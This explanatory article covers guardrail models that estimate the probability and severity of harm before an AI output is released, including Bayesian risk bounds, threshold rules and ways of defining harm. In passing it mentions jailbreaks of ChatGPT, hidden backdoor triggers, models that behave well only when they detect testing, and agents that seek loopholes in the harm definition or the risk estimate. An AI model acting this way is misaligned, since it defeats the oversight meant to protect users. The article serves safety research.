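# Guardrail models that estimate the probability and severity of harm from a request

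## What a guardrail model that estimates risk does

A guardrail model is an AI model that estimates how likely another AI system's answer or action is to lead to serious harm, before the user sees the answer or a software agent carries out the action. If the estimate is too high, the answer or action is blocked. Many AI services already run simpler filters, mostly classifiers that sort text into allowed and forbidden kinds. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of neural networks, has worked on a more ambitious version since early 2024, with colleagues at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and later at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. Their model forecasts consequences while considering several rival explanations of the evidence. The guarantees they have proved so far concern ideal calculations, which a real neural network can only approximate.

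### From request to decision

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to close a security hole in its booking system. The agent (the answering model) writes a patch and proposes to install it. A layer of software between the agent and the outside world holds the patch back, gets the guardrail model's forecast of the patch's likely benefits and harms, and compares that forecast with limits people set beforehand. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on the checks that should surround powerful AI systems, also uses a software patch as its example.

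The guardrail model receives the patch, the situation (which may include earlier requests), and a description of the outcome to avoid, such as "patient records become unusable". This outcome is the harm event, H, which people specify and which either happens or doesn't. The model returns a probability of H, and ordinary code compares that probability with a number called the refusal threshold, θ. The system applies the patch if the probability is below θ and abstains if it is above. Abstaining means withholding the patch or falling back on a safe default, such as leaving the old version running and calling an engineer.

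A hospital with an open security hole is already at some risk, though, so the probability of H alone can mislead. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead compare the probability of H if the system releases its output with the probability of H if it abstains. They measure the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the system abstains when the gap reaches θ. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is a gap of about 1.39, while a rise from 40% to 40.3% is a gap of only about 0.01, even though both add 0.3 percentage points. The rule is therefore strict where harm is initially rare, and rather lenient about adding a little risk to a situation that is already dangerous.

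It also treats abstention as the careful choice. Where doing nothing is itself risky, as it is for the hospital, Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs a separate analysis and that an agent needs a conservative default action.

The 2026 design applies the same check to the forecaster's own answers. A published forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, so the system estimates the effects of publishing a forecast before releasing it. Training never rewards the forecaster for the effects of its forecasts. Only the surrounding code acts on the forecasts, using explicit rules that people can audit.

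### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

A guardrail model uses hypotheses to estimate the probability of harm. A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the data that also predicts an action's effects. Usually several hypotheses fit the data, and they may predict different effects for the action being evaluated.

Each hypothesis has a weight, called its prior, before the data come in. In a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests giving simpler hypotheses more weight, for example by halving the prior for every extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The resulting weights are called posteriors.

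One hypothesis is that the hospital's patch is sound, and the other is that it corrupts records under heavy load. A trial run then produces an odd error message. A faulty patch would produce this message 50% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time, though these numbers are invented for the example.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the error message | Product | Posterior | Probability of H if installed |
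|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is sound | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| The patch corrupts records under load | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The weighted average of the last column gives a single figure for the risk. With the priors as weights, it is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 2%. With the posteriors, it is nearly 11%. If the hospital has set θ at 5%, the guardrail would have allowed the patch before the trial run but blocks it after one error message.

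A real guardrail model would have far too many hypotheses to list in a table like this, so Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate the calculation.

### What the number means

A classifier can judge whether a text looks forbidden without predicting what the text will lead to. It may therefore miss a patch that wipes a database but doesn't look suspicious, or flag a frank list of poisoning symptoms that could save a life. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states formally that without a model of the world, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, although people often want to verify how outcomes relate to inputs. The forecast must also be causal, counting only the harm that the answer would cause. People who ask about the symptoms of poisoning are more likely than others to be dealing with a poisoning, but the answer did not cause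 it. This is another reason to compare release with abstention, since a danger that already existed appears in both forecasts.

An average estimate can also be lower than the true risk. Before the error message, the hospital's average was about 2%, but the hypothesis that the patch was faulty predicted 20%. If the patch was faulty, the average understated the danger roughly tenfold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong whenever that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest forecast of harm cannot be lower than the correct member's. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so the method leaves out the far-fetched ones and searches the rest for a cautious hypothesis,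 one that the data still allow and that predicts a high probability of harm. This search yields a risk bound, a figure that the true probability does not exceed, under stated assumptions and with a stated confidence. One assumption is that the correct theory is among the hypotheses considered. The drawback of this caution is that a guardrail using the 20% figure would have refused the patch before the trial run.

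A small risk per request can add up to a large risk across a whole system. If every action in a series of 25 carries a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. This calculation comes from the 2024 paper, and the paper's experiment supports it. In a simulated game of up to 25 moves, where a large enough payout blew up the machine, Bengio and colleagues gave one guardrail the true probability of an explosion at every move. Almost no games ended in an explosion when the threshold was low, but many did when it was 10%. Since the guardrail had the true probabilities, the problem was entirely that the 10% threshold was too high for a series of moves. In a commercial service that handles a million independent requests a day, a one-in-a-million risk per request gives a 63% chance of at least one harm every day. Holding the daily chance to 1% would require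 a risk of about one in a hundred million per request.

Requests are often not independent. An agent can copy a password in one step and open a network connection in another, and each step may look harmless by itself. The 2026 safety argument therefore includes a separate limit for the whole run of a deployed system. Keeping each release under θ does not guarantee that the run stays under this limit. Bengio and colleagues assume that it does for their ideal forecaster, but say that anyone who builds such a system must establish that it does, perhaps with a risk budget that successive releases use up.

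Finally, a probability can express chance in the world or ignorance about it. Suppose the average estimate of the chance that a patch will destroy the records is 5%. The chance might be 5% under every hypothesis. Or it might be 100% under a hypothesis with 5% of the posterior weight and 0% under all the others. The most cautious forecast is 5% in the first case and 100% in the second. More evidence can reduce only ignorance. In the second case, a trial on a copy of the database could show which hypothesis is right, but in the first, the chance would stay at one in twenty however many trials were run.

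Limited computing power adds another kind of ignorance, because the network may not have had enough computation to work out an answer even when the data settles the question. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to handle Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a probability and which posterior weights alone do not express.

### Why testing before deployment is not enough

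Developers already test models for dangerous behaviour before release, using benchmark questions and red-teamers, people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, thinks the law should require such tests, but calls them "spot checks". Bad behaviour in a test shows that something needs fixing, but passing every test is much weaker evidence of safety. A model that fails on one request in a thousand will still pass a thousand randomly drawn tests about 37% of the time.

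Random draws are the favourable case for testing. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, so long as conditions stay the same. That estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Conditions can change abruptly for language models, because users look for cases that nobody tried. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A model can even have a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. Bengio worries most that an AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

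Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is optimistic, because bridge builders could draw on mechanics and nobody has a theory of similar quality for predicting what a chatbot's answer will cause.

A guardrail model has to assess only the request it receives, which is a smaller task than checking an AI system's astronomically many possible inputs in advance. But it still has to extrapolate when a request is unlike anything in its data. The 2026 safety argument explicitly leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

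### Origins and present state

In his February 2024 post, Bengio asked whether one could design a provably safe AI with enough computing power. He proposed keeping track of every plausible hypothesis and rejecting an action if any of them predicts major harm. The correct hypothesis would be among them, so any action it predicts would cause major harm would be rejected. He wrote that the most serious failure of an approximation of this method would be a network giving almost no weight to a hypothesis that deserves a lot. Drawing samples from that same network would not reveal the error.

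*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio co-wrote, placed the idea in a wider programme later that year. A "guaranteed safe" system has a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof covering all inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. Bengio's guardrail is meant to provide the converging estimate. Its weighted hypotheses serve as the world model, the harm event as the specification, and the comparison with θ as the verifier's check.

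The paper with the wise committee followed in August 2024 and supplied the first theorems. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented a broader plan, without equations, for a system called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain observations and answer questions about them, with no goals to pursue. One of its three proposed uses was as a guardrail for AI agents. The others were speeding up science and helping researchers build still more capable AI safely.

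Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. Mila incubated LawZero, which chose a non-profit structure to protect its work from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The Logic reported initial donations of US$30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported $40 million. The two figures roughly agree if the larger one is in Canadian dollars.

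LawZero's formal safety argument, released in mid-2026, bounds the probability that training produces a forecaster that would let serious harm through the guardrail. The 2024 theorems instead bound the risk of an action, given correct Bayesian calculations. The new bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous forecasters at any given level of training error before training begins, and the factor by which training could raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small because a dangerous forecaster would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many requests, and nothing in training encourages that. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or adversarial requests.

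On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. The money is meant to pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. Be Giant reported that, as of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

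## Defining the harmful outcome and its severity

People choose which outcome counts as the harm event H. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues deliberately did not commit to a definition of harm, so their bounds apply to any outcome that people can express as a yes-or-no event.

### What the description has to settle

In the 2026 version, H is a statement in ordinary language, which the forecaster can use only if it is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues give "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example that qualifies and "Red is the best color" as one that does not. The hospital's "patient records become unusable" is closer to the rain example but still leaves a lot unspecified.

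The description of the outcome doesn't specify how many records become unusable or for how long. It also lacks a time horizon. If a patch has a 0.1% chance of destroying the records in any given month, the risk over ten years is about 11%, so a probability without a time horizon means very little. The hospital also has to decide whose records count, since a clinic across town may use the same database.

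The hardest choice is which event in the causal chain to define as H. An answer about a poison hurts somebody only after the requester reads it, decides to act, obtains the ingredients and gives the poison to someone. H could be the event at the start of this chain ("the answer contains working instructions") or the one at the end ("somebody dies of poisoning"). The early event is easier to check, because an expert can judge it by reading the answer, but it also includes instructions that a toxicologist needs and nobody misuses. People care about the late event, but its probability depends on what a stranger decides to do, and there are fewer recorded cases to learn from.

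The 2024 paper gives a formula that separates the forecast from the judgement about harm. For a given hypothesis, an action a in situation s leads to various possible next situations s′, and

P(H | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H | s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible next situations. Suppose the patch leaves the booking system working normally with probability 97%, very slow with probability 2%, and without its records with probability 1%. The hospital is sure that losing the records counts as harm, and gives a 10% chance that a very slow system counts as "unusable". The probability of H is then 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1, or 1.2%. If nobody has recorded which past situations were harmful, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a language model could supply the judgements, though perhaps unreliably.

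### From one event to a curve

If H is a yes-or-no event, losing a hundred records counts the same as losing a million. Designers can address this by building a cutoff into H, as the published examples do. In the 2024 game with the exploding machine, Bengio and colleagues set the payout that triggered an explosion near the average payout of the best available move, so that an agent seeking high payouts would repeatedly risk an explosion. The 2026 examples include severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy chatbot users and a concentration of money, computing power or political influence in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold".

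Since the bounds work for any H, a designer can use many cutoffs instead of one. Let L be the size of the loss, and let the events be "L is at least s" for a range of values of s. Plotting the probability of each event against s gives an exceedance curve. The curve never rises as s increases, because a loss of at least 1,000 is also a loss of at least 100. A neural network that estimates each point separately might break this rule, so its developers would have to enforce it. They would also have to choose the unit for L, and putting deaths and lost records on one scale is a value judgement.

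Three standard measures boil the curve down to a single number. Expected loss is the average of L over all cases, and it equals the area under the exceedance curve. Value at risk, for a tail of size q, is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most q. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases:

CVaR(q) = (1/q) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to q.

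Suppose request A has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, and request B has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000. Otherwise, neither causes any loss.

| Measure | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 |
| Value at risk, worst 0.1% | 100 | 0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average loss in the worst millionth | 100 | 1,000,000 |

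For A, the bad outcome covers 1% of cases, so every case in the worst 0.1% is a loss of 100. For B, the worst 0.1% is a thousand cases in every million. One of them loses 1,000,000 and the other 999 lose nothing, so the average loss is 1,000. Value at risk is zero for B because B's disaster is rarer than 0.1%, and the measure ignores the size of losses beyond the cutoff. Conditional value at risk includes those losses, but it separates B from A only if the designer chooses a small enough tail, since at 1% it is the same for both requests.

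Expected loss limits the chance of a severe loss but doesn't determine it. The limit comes from Markov's inequality, which applies to any loss that is never negative: P(L ≥ s) ≤ E[L]/s, where E[L] is the expected loss and s is any positive amount. If the chance of losing s or more were any higher, those cases alone would push the average above E[L]. With an expected loss of 1, the chance of losing 100 or more is at most 1%. This bound is exact for A but ten thousand times too high for B. For a loss of 1,000 or more, the bound is 0.1%, but the true chance is zero for A and one in a million for B.

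Suppose a guardrail used Markov's inequality to hold the chance of losing 100 or more to one in a million. It would have to refuse every request with an expected loss above 0.0001, including B, which already meets the one-in-a-million limit. Estimating the exceedance curve directly avoids these unnecessary refusals but requires estimating very small probabilities.

If the data can't settle whether a request is like A or like B, each hypothesis has its own curve. A cautious guardrail that takes the highest forecast at every cutoff gets a 1% chance that the loss reaches any cutoff up to 100, and a one-in-a-million chance that it reaches any higher cutoff up to 1,000,000. The area under this combined curve is about 2, though the expected loss is 1 under either hypothesis. Taking the highest forecast at every cutoff is safe, but anyone who wants to limit expected loss should calculate it under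 each hypothesis first and then take the highest figure.

### When the requester could have found it elsewhere

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes for an action to harm someone, so "the answer causes a death" is less precise than it sounds. The dispute matters for guardrails because much dangerous information is already in libraries and on the web, where a user could find it without the model's help.

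The most widely held view of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula that compares a person's actual well-being, U, with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving a placebo. The harm is the average of max(0, U under the default − actual U) over what might have happened under the default. Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits to some people from cancelling harms to others.

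Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either drug. But the first drug kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without it. The formula therefore gives an expected harm of zero for the first drug and 0.1 for the second, and Richens and colleagues argue that doctors rightly prefer the first.

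A guardrail that compares only the overall chance of death with and without each drug would rate the two drugs equally, because both cut it from 50% to 20%. To distinguish them, H would have to be defined as "a patient dies who would have survived without the drug". Nobody can observe that event directly. Given only the survival figures, the share of patients harmed by either drug could be anything from zero (if everyone who died would have died anyway) to 20% (if all of them would have lived). Narrowing that range requires knowing how the drug works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) find a similar limit for AI systems' beliefs. An observer who watches a system's decisions can put bounds on how much harm the system expects them to cause, but can't determine the exact amount.

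Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from causation instead. Under their definition, an action caused an outcome if both occurred and a different action would have led to a different outcome with some other facts held as they actually were. A further condition removes irrelevant parts of the cause. The action is harmful if it causes a person's well-being to fall below a default level. This definition also requires people to choose a default, but the default is a level of well-being rather than an action. Beckers and colleagues consider disagreement about the default a strength of the definition because it shows what people are really arguing about. For example, when a hospital's software misses an operable tumour, the family compares the patient's death with what a human doctor would have achieved, while the hospital may compare it only with outcomes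 possible under its policy of using the software.

When another cause would have led to the same outcome, keeping some facts fixed can change whether an action counts as harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so simply comparing outcomes with and without the bombing finds no harm. But the rebels did not in fact attack. If that fact is kept fixed, the refugees live without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues also accept that some complicated cases need more than their basic formula, and offer a version that follows harm along particular causal paths.

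Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a poison, gets an answer and uses the poison to kill a neighbour. If the chatbot had refused, he would have found the same instructions in a library book. On the basic counterfactual account, with refusal as the default, the answer did no harm, because the neighbour would have died anyway. On the causal account, the answer did harm, because the neighbour lives if we remove the answer while holding fixed the fact that the man never opened the book.

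Suppose 1% of the people who send a certain request would kill someone if they got an answer, and nine in ten of those would do so even without the chatbot. Answering then adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a death, but the answer would play a part in a killing 1% of the time. With a limit of 0.5%, a guardrail would release the answer if it measured the added risk, and block it if it measured how often the answer plays a part in a killing.

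Designers can choose between the two accounts by how they word H, at least when the guardrail measures risk relative to abstaining. If H is "somebody dies of poisoning", the probability is 1% with the answer and 0.9% without it, so the answer adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. If H is "somebody dies of poisoning by a person who used this answer", the probability without the answer is zero, so the entire probability with the answer counts as added risk.

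Under the counterfactual wording, a guardrail doesn't refuse people information they could look up in a minute. But calling information "available elsewhere" means predicting that people would get it anyway, and that is easy to overestimate. A book in a distant library takes effort to find and understand, and some people would give up. Also, if ten chatbots each release the instructions because the other nine would, none of them adds any risk by this measure, yet together they make the instructions easy to get. The causal wording avoids both problems, but it makes the guardrail refuse many answers that would change nothing. That seems justified for harms on the scale of a mass poisoning, but probably not for the side effects of common medicines.

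### One sentence, several readings

Even a carefully worded sentence can have more than one meaning, so Bengio and colleagues treat the meaning of H as another unknown. Each hypothesis includes a reading of the sentence, which is weighted in the same way as its other parts.

Suppose the hospital's phrase "patient records become unusable" has two plausible readings. The first, with weight 0.7, is that the records are permanently lost, and the patch has a 0.1% chance of causing that. The second, with weight 0.3, is that staff can't open the records for an hour or more, and the patch has a 4% chance of causing that. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 1.3%. If the hospital's limit is 2%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the patch, while one that searches for a cautious hypothesis uses the 4% estimate and blocks it.

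The argument for following the stricter reading of what counts as harm is that wrongly choosing the looser one does more damage. If a hospital wants to prevent even an hour's outage but the guardrail counts only permanent loss as harm, the guardrail could allow a request that causes the outage the hospital wanted to avoid. The opposite mistake would delay a patch and perhaps irritate an engineer.

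More data of the ordinary kind may not help either, because two hypotheses that predict the same observations keep the same relative weights however many observations come in. The 2024 paper makes this point about "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded", two readings that differ only when the record fails or somebody tampers with it. Logs from the booking system can't show what the hospital's managers meant by the sentence, so when the readings disagree about a particular patch, it makes sense to ask the managers.

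The stricter reading has to be plausible. An absurdly strict reading could count records as "unusable" when their font changes, and a guardrail that applied it would block every update. The plausibility threshold excludes such readings, and its level determines how much a bit of careless wording inconveniences the user.

The 2026 design does not let the forecaster confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data logically exclude it. Bengio and colleagues say that a hazardous reading then pushes the estimate towards withholding by itself. In an averaged estimate, though, it does so only in proportion to its weight, which was not enough to block the patch in the hospital example. The 2024 search for a cautious hypothesis gives more protection here. A designer who uses the average would need a lower threshold to get the same effect.

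All this assumes that a network can turn an ordinary sentence into a set of precise interpretations and weight them sensibly. The 2024 paper lists that as an open problem, because people can't label enough examples to specify every constraint. The 2026 paper treats it as an assumption, supported by the language skills of existing models, and proposes tests such as checking whether the estimate changes when someone paraphrases the sentence.

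### Does anyone know how to choose H?

A sceptic can object that this approach depends on a definition of harm that nobody has settled. The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent concepts. Even people who agree on a definition may disagree about which harms are serious enough to block an answer, and whose interests count. The forecaster can't settle these disagreements, since Bengio and colleagues say it is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth.

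Bengio and colleagues accept most of the objection. They describe choosing H as a very difficult normative decision that people should make, and do not resolve it themselves. They also say that an H able to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a determined search for its loopholes, would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. But they argue that H does not need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system's safety, and the forecaster does not learn to pursue it as a goal.

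Suppose a system were trained to avoid the outcome "patient records become unusable". Training would reward any behaviour that satisfies the wording, including leaving every record readable but attached to the wrong patient. Nothing in the 2026 forecaster's training pushes it towards such a loophole. A patch that mixes up the records might still get through, but only if somebody happens to propose one.

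The reply works well for the forecaster, but less well for a guardrail placed in front of an AI agent. If training rewards the agent for completing tasks, and blocked actions don't complete tasks, the agent has a reason to look for actions that H doesn't cover, which brings back the loophole problem. The 2024 paper raises a related worry, that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. So when the agent is capable, H needs to be much better than the reply suggests.

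Designers can make H more robust by using several events that most people would agree are bad, instead of one general definition of harm. The bounds on their probabilities add up, so if each of three events has a probability of at most 0.1%, the probability that at least one happens is at most 0.3%. But the list can still omit harms that its authors failed to think of, and nothing in the formal guarantee shows when it does. If the system's outputs can't affect H at all, every forecaster counts as safe and the theorem holds trivially.

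The 2026 argument about training is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so whether it applies also depends on the choice of H. In the chatbot example, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail wrongly approving 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of forecasters made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only an illustration, since real errors are not independent. But if H is "one person obtains working instructions for a nerve agent", a single wrong estimate may be enough, and the same calculation gives 1%.

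## How competing hypotheses give an upper bound on the risk

Suppose the committee of wise people has ten members, one of whom is right. A hospital asks them whether a change to its computers is dangerous. Nine members put the probability of harm at 0.1%, and one puts it at 60%. The committee would declare the change safe by majority vote, while an equal-weight average of the forecasts gives about 6%. If the dissenter is right, the vote is wrong and the average is about a tenth of the true risk. The highest forecast, 60%, is at least as high as the true risk, whichever member is right.

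But using the highest forecast also lets the theory that predicts the most harm block a request on its own, even if that theory is implausible. Bengio and colleagues therefore discount or leave out implausible theories, though this could exclude the correct one. Their theorems, which they published in peer-reviewed form in 2025, give conditions under which that is unlikely.

One example will serve for all of the theorems. The hospital's agent proposes to move the patient records to a new server, and H is again "patient records become unusable". Three hypotheses about the copying tool have survived the data so far (the numbers are invented):

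| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of H | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The tool cuts off long files | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| The tool overwrites the originals when the disk is nearly full | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |

The products add up to an average estimate of 0.0137, or about 1.4%. Most of this comes from the overwriting hypothesis, even though it has only 2% of the weight.

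### When the data are independent

The mathematics is simplest when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, such as test runs of the copying tool on randomly chosen files under constant conditions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues pick the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. They prove that after some number N of observations, the probability of harm under this hypothesis is at least as high as the true probability of harm. In the table, this is the overwriting hypothesis, under which the probability of harm is 60%.

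The proof relies on a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. It implies that the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to 1 as independent data accumulate, so from some point on the truth outweighs every rival. Let p* and h* be the posterior and harm probability of the truth, and let p and h be those of the hypothesis that the rule picks. The rule picks the largest product, so p × h ≥ p* × h*. Once the truth has the largest posterior, p* ≥ p, and therefore

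p* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p* × h*.

Dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*, which is the bound.

The rule can badly underestimate the risk before the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. Suppose further tests cut the posterior of the overwriting hypothesis from 0.02 to 0.001 and raise that of the working tool to 0.919. The products are now 0.0006 for overwriting, 0.0008 for cut-off files and 0.0009 for the working tool, so the rule selects the working tool and gives a risk of 0.1%. This is less than half the average estimate of 0.23%, and a tenth of the true risk if the tool cuts off long files.

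The theorem doesn't give a value for N, and nobody can calculate one without knowing which hypothesis is true, because the speed of learning depends on how similar the rivals are to the true hypothesis. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio between the true hypothesis's posterior and a rival's grows on average by the relative entropy, which is small when the two make similar predictions. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a thousandth of a rival's weight and predicts an error message in 5% of test runs. It takes roughly 14 runs to reach the rival's weight if the rival predicts an error message in 50% of runs, but about 7,400 if the rival predicts one in 6%. A guardrail with a large stock of hypotheses will have rivals much closer to the true one than that, and it can't tell whether N has passed.

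The theorem also assumes that no two hypotheses make identical predictions about the data. This is a strong assumption for rare harms. Two hypotheses might agree about every test run and disagree only about what happens when the disk is full, which has never been tested. Testing then never changes their relative weights. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and a harm probability of 60%, the product is 0.06. If the false one has a weight of 0.9 and a harm probability of 10%, the product is 0.09. The rule then picks the false hypothesis however long testing continues, and understates the risk sixfold.

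### How far the truth can fall

An agent's data are not independent. The agent's actions on Monday change what the hospital's logs contain on Tuesday, and users reword their requests after a refusal. Bengio and colleagues accept that independence is unrealistic and prove further results without assuming it. In these results, each hypothesis assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and any observation may depend on all the earlier ones. Two hypotheses may also assign the same probabilities to all the data.

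Under these conditions, the posterior of the truth is unlikely to fall far below its prior, though it need not approach 1. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior never falls below δ times the prior, however much data arrives. For example, if the prior is 10% and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the posterior never falls below 1%.

To see why, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the truth, so that W is large when the truth looks implausible. Suppose the next observation is z. The truth gives z a probability p*(z), and the average over all hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors, gives it a probability m(z). By Bayes' rule,

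new W = old W × m(z) / p*(z).

The truth generates the data, so z occurs with probability p*(z). In the average of the new W over all possible observations, p*(z) therefore cancels:

average new W = Σ p*(z) × old W × m(z) / p*(z) = old W × Σ m(z) ≤ old W.

The last step holds because the probabilities m(z) add up to at most 1 over the observations possible under the true hypothesis. So W doesn't rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

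Suppose the hospital's software patch from the earlier example is faulty, a hypothesis with a prior of 0.10, so W starts at 10. A trial run of a faulty patch produces the odd error message half the time. If the message appears, the posterior of the true hypothesis rises to 0.53 and W falls to 1.9. If it doesn't appear, the posterior falls to 0.055 and W rises to 18.1. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average W after the trial is still 10, which means that a single observation can mislead but observations don't mislead on average.

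Jean Ville proved the remaining step in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ times its starting value is at most 1/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If the price never rises on average, nobody can expect to profit from the share. But if it had more than a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it once it had grown tenfold. Since W starts at 1 divided by the prior of the truth, setting λ to 1/δ gives the result.

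Markov's inequality would give the same limit for any one moment chosen in advance. A guardrail that keeps checking requests as new data arrive needs Ville's inequality, which covers every moment at once.

In general, this limit is close to the best possible. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses in which the true one gives the first observation a probability of δ, the rival predicts it with certainty, and both treat all later data as fair coin flips. If δ and the prior on the truth are both 0.1, there is a 10% chance that this observation occurs and cuts the posterior of the truth to 1.1%, and no later data can raise it again. Ville's inequality is exact for some processes that change continuously in time, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls it "quite tight" in practice, where data arrive one observation at a time.

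### From a surviving truth to a bound on harm

A limit on how far the truth can fall gives a crude bound straight away. Bengio and colleagues call it weak. Take the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and divide it by δ times the prior of the truth:

true risk ≤ max (posterior × harm probability) / (δ × prior of the truth).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every request. The true hypothesis is one of those considered, so the largest product of posterior and risk is at least the true hypothesis's posterior times the true risk. That posterior is at least δ times the true hypothesis's prior.

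In the server example, the largest product is 0.012. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.012 / 0.01, or 1.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Better evidence wouldn't help much, because dividing by 0.01 multiplies the largest product by 100. Even if the hospital were practically certain that the tool works, and so that the risk is 0.1%, the weak bound would be about 10%.

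The stronger bound removes this inflation by dropping implausible hypotheses. The method ranks hypotheses by posterior and keeps one only if its posterior is at least α (the plausibility cut) times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the hypotheses that remain, which form the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true risk, at any moment or for any request.

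A combined posterior is never more than 1, so the set includes every hypothesis with a posterior of α or more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. The true hypothesis then stays in the set, so the highest harm probability in the set can't be lower than the true probability. The set is also always finite. If the leading hypothesis has a posterior of 90% and α is 1%, the set contains at most 11 hypotheses.

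The choice of α matters a lot in the server example, where the overwriting hypothesis has a posterior of 0.02 and the combined posterior down to its rank is 1.

| Plausibility cut α | Hypotheses kept | Risk bound | Confidence if the truth has a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The tool works; it cuts off long files | 0.01 | about 50% |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.6 | about 90% |

The condition on α determines the confidence in the bound. With α at 0.01 and a prior of 0.1, δ has to be slightly more than 0.1. With α at 0.05, δ has to be slightly more than 0.5, so the 1% bound is guaranteed to hold only with a probability just under 0.5. That bound is lower than the average estimate of 1.4% because the cut removes the overwriting hypothesis completely, while the average still gives it a small weight. Searching for a cautious hypothesis can therefore be less cautious than averaging. With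 α at 1, only the leading hypothesis would remain, and the "bound" would be 0.1%.

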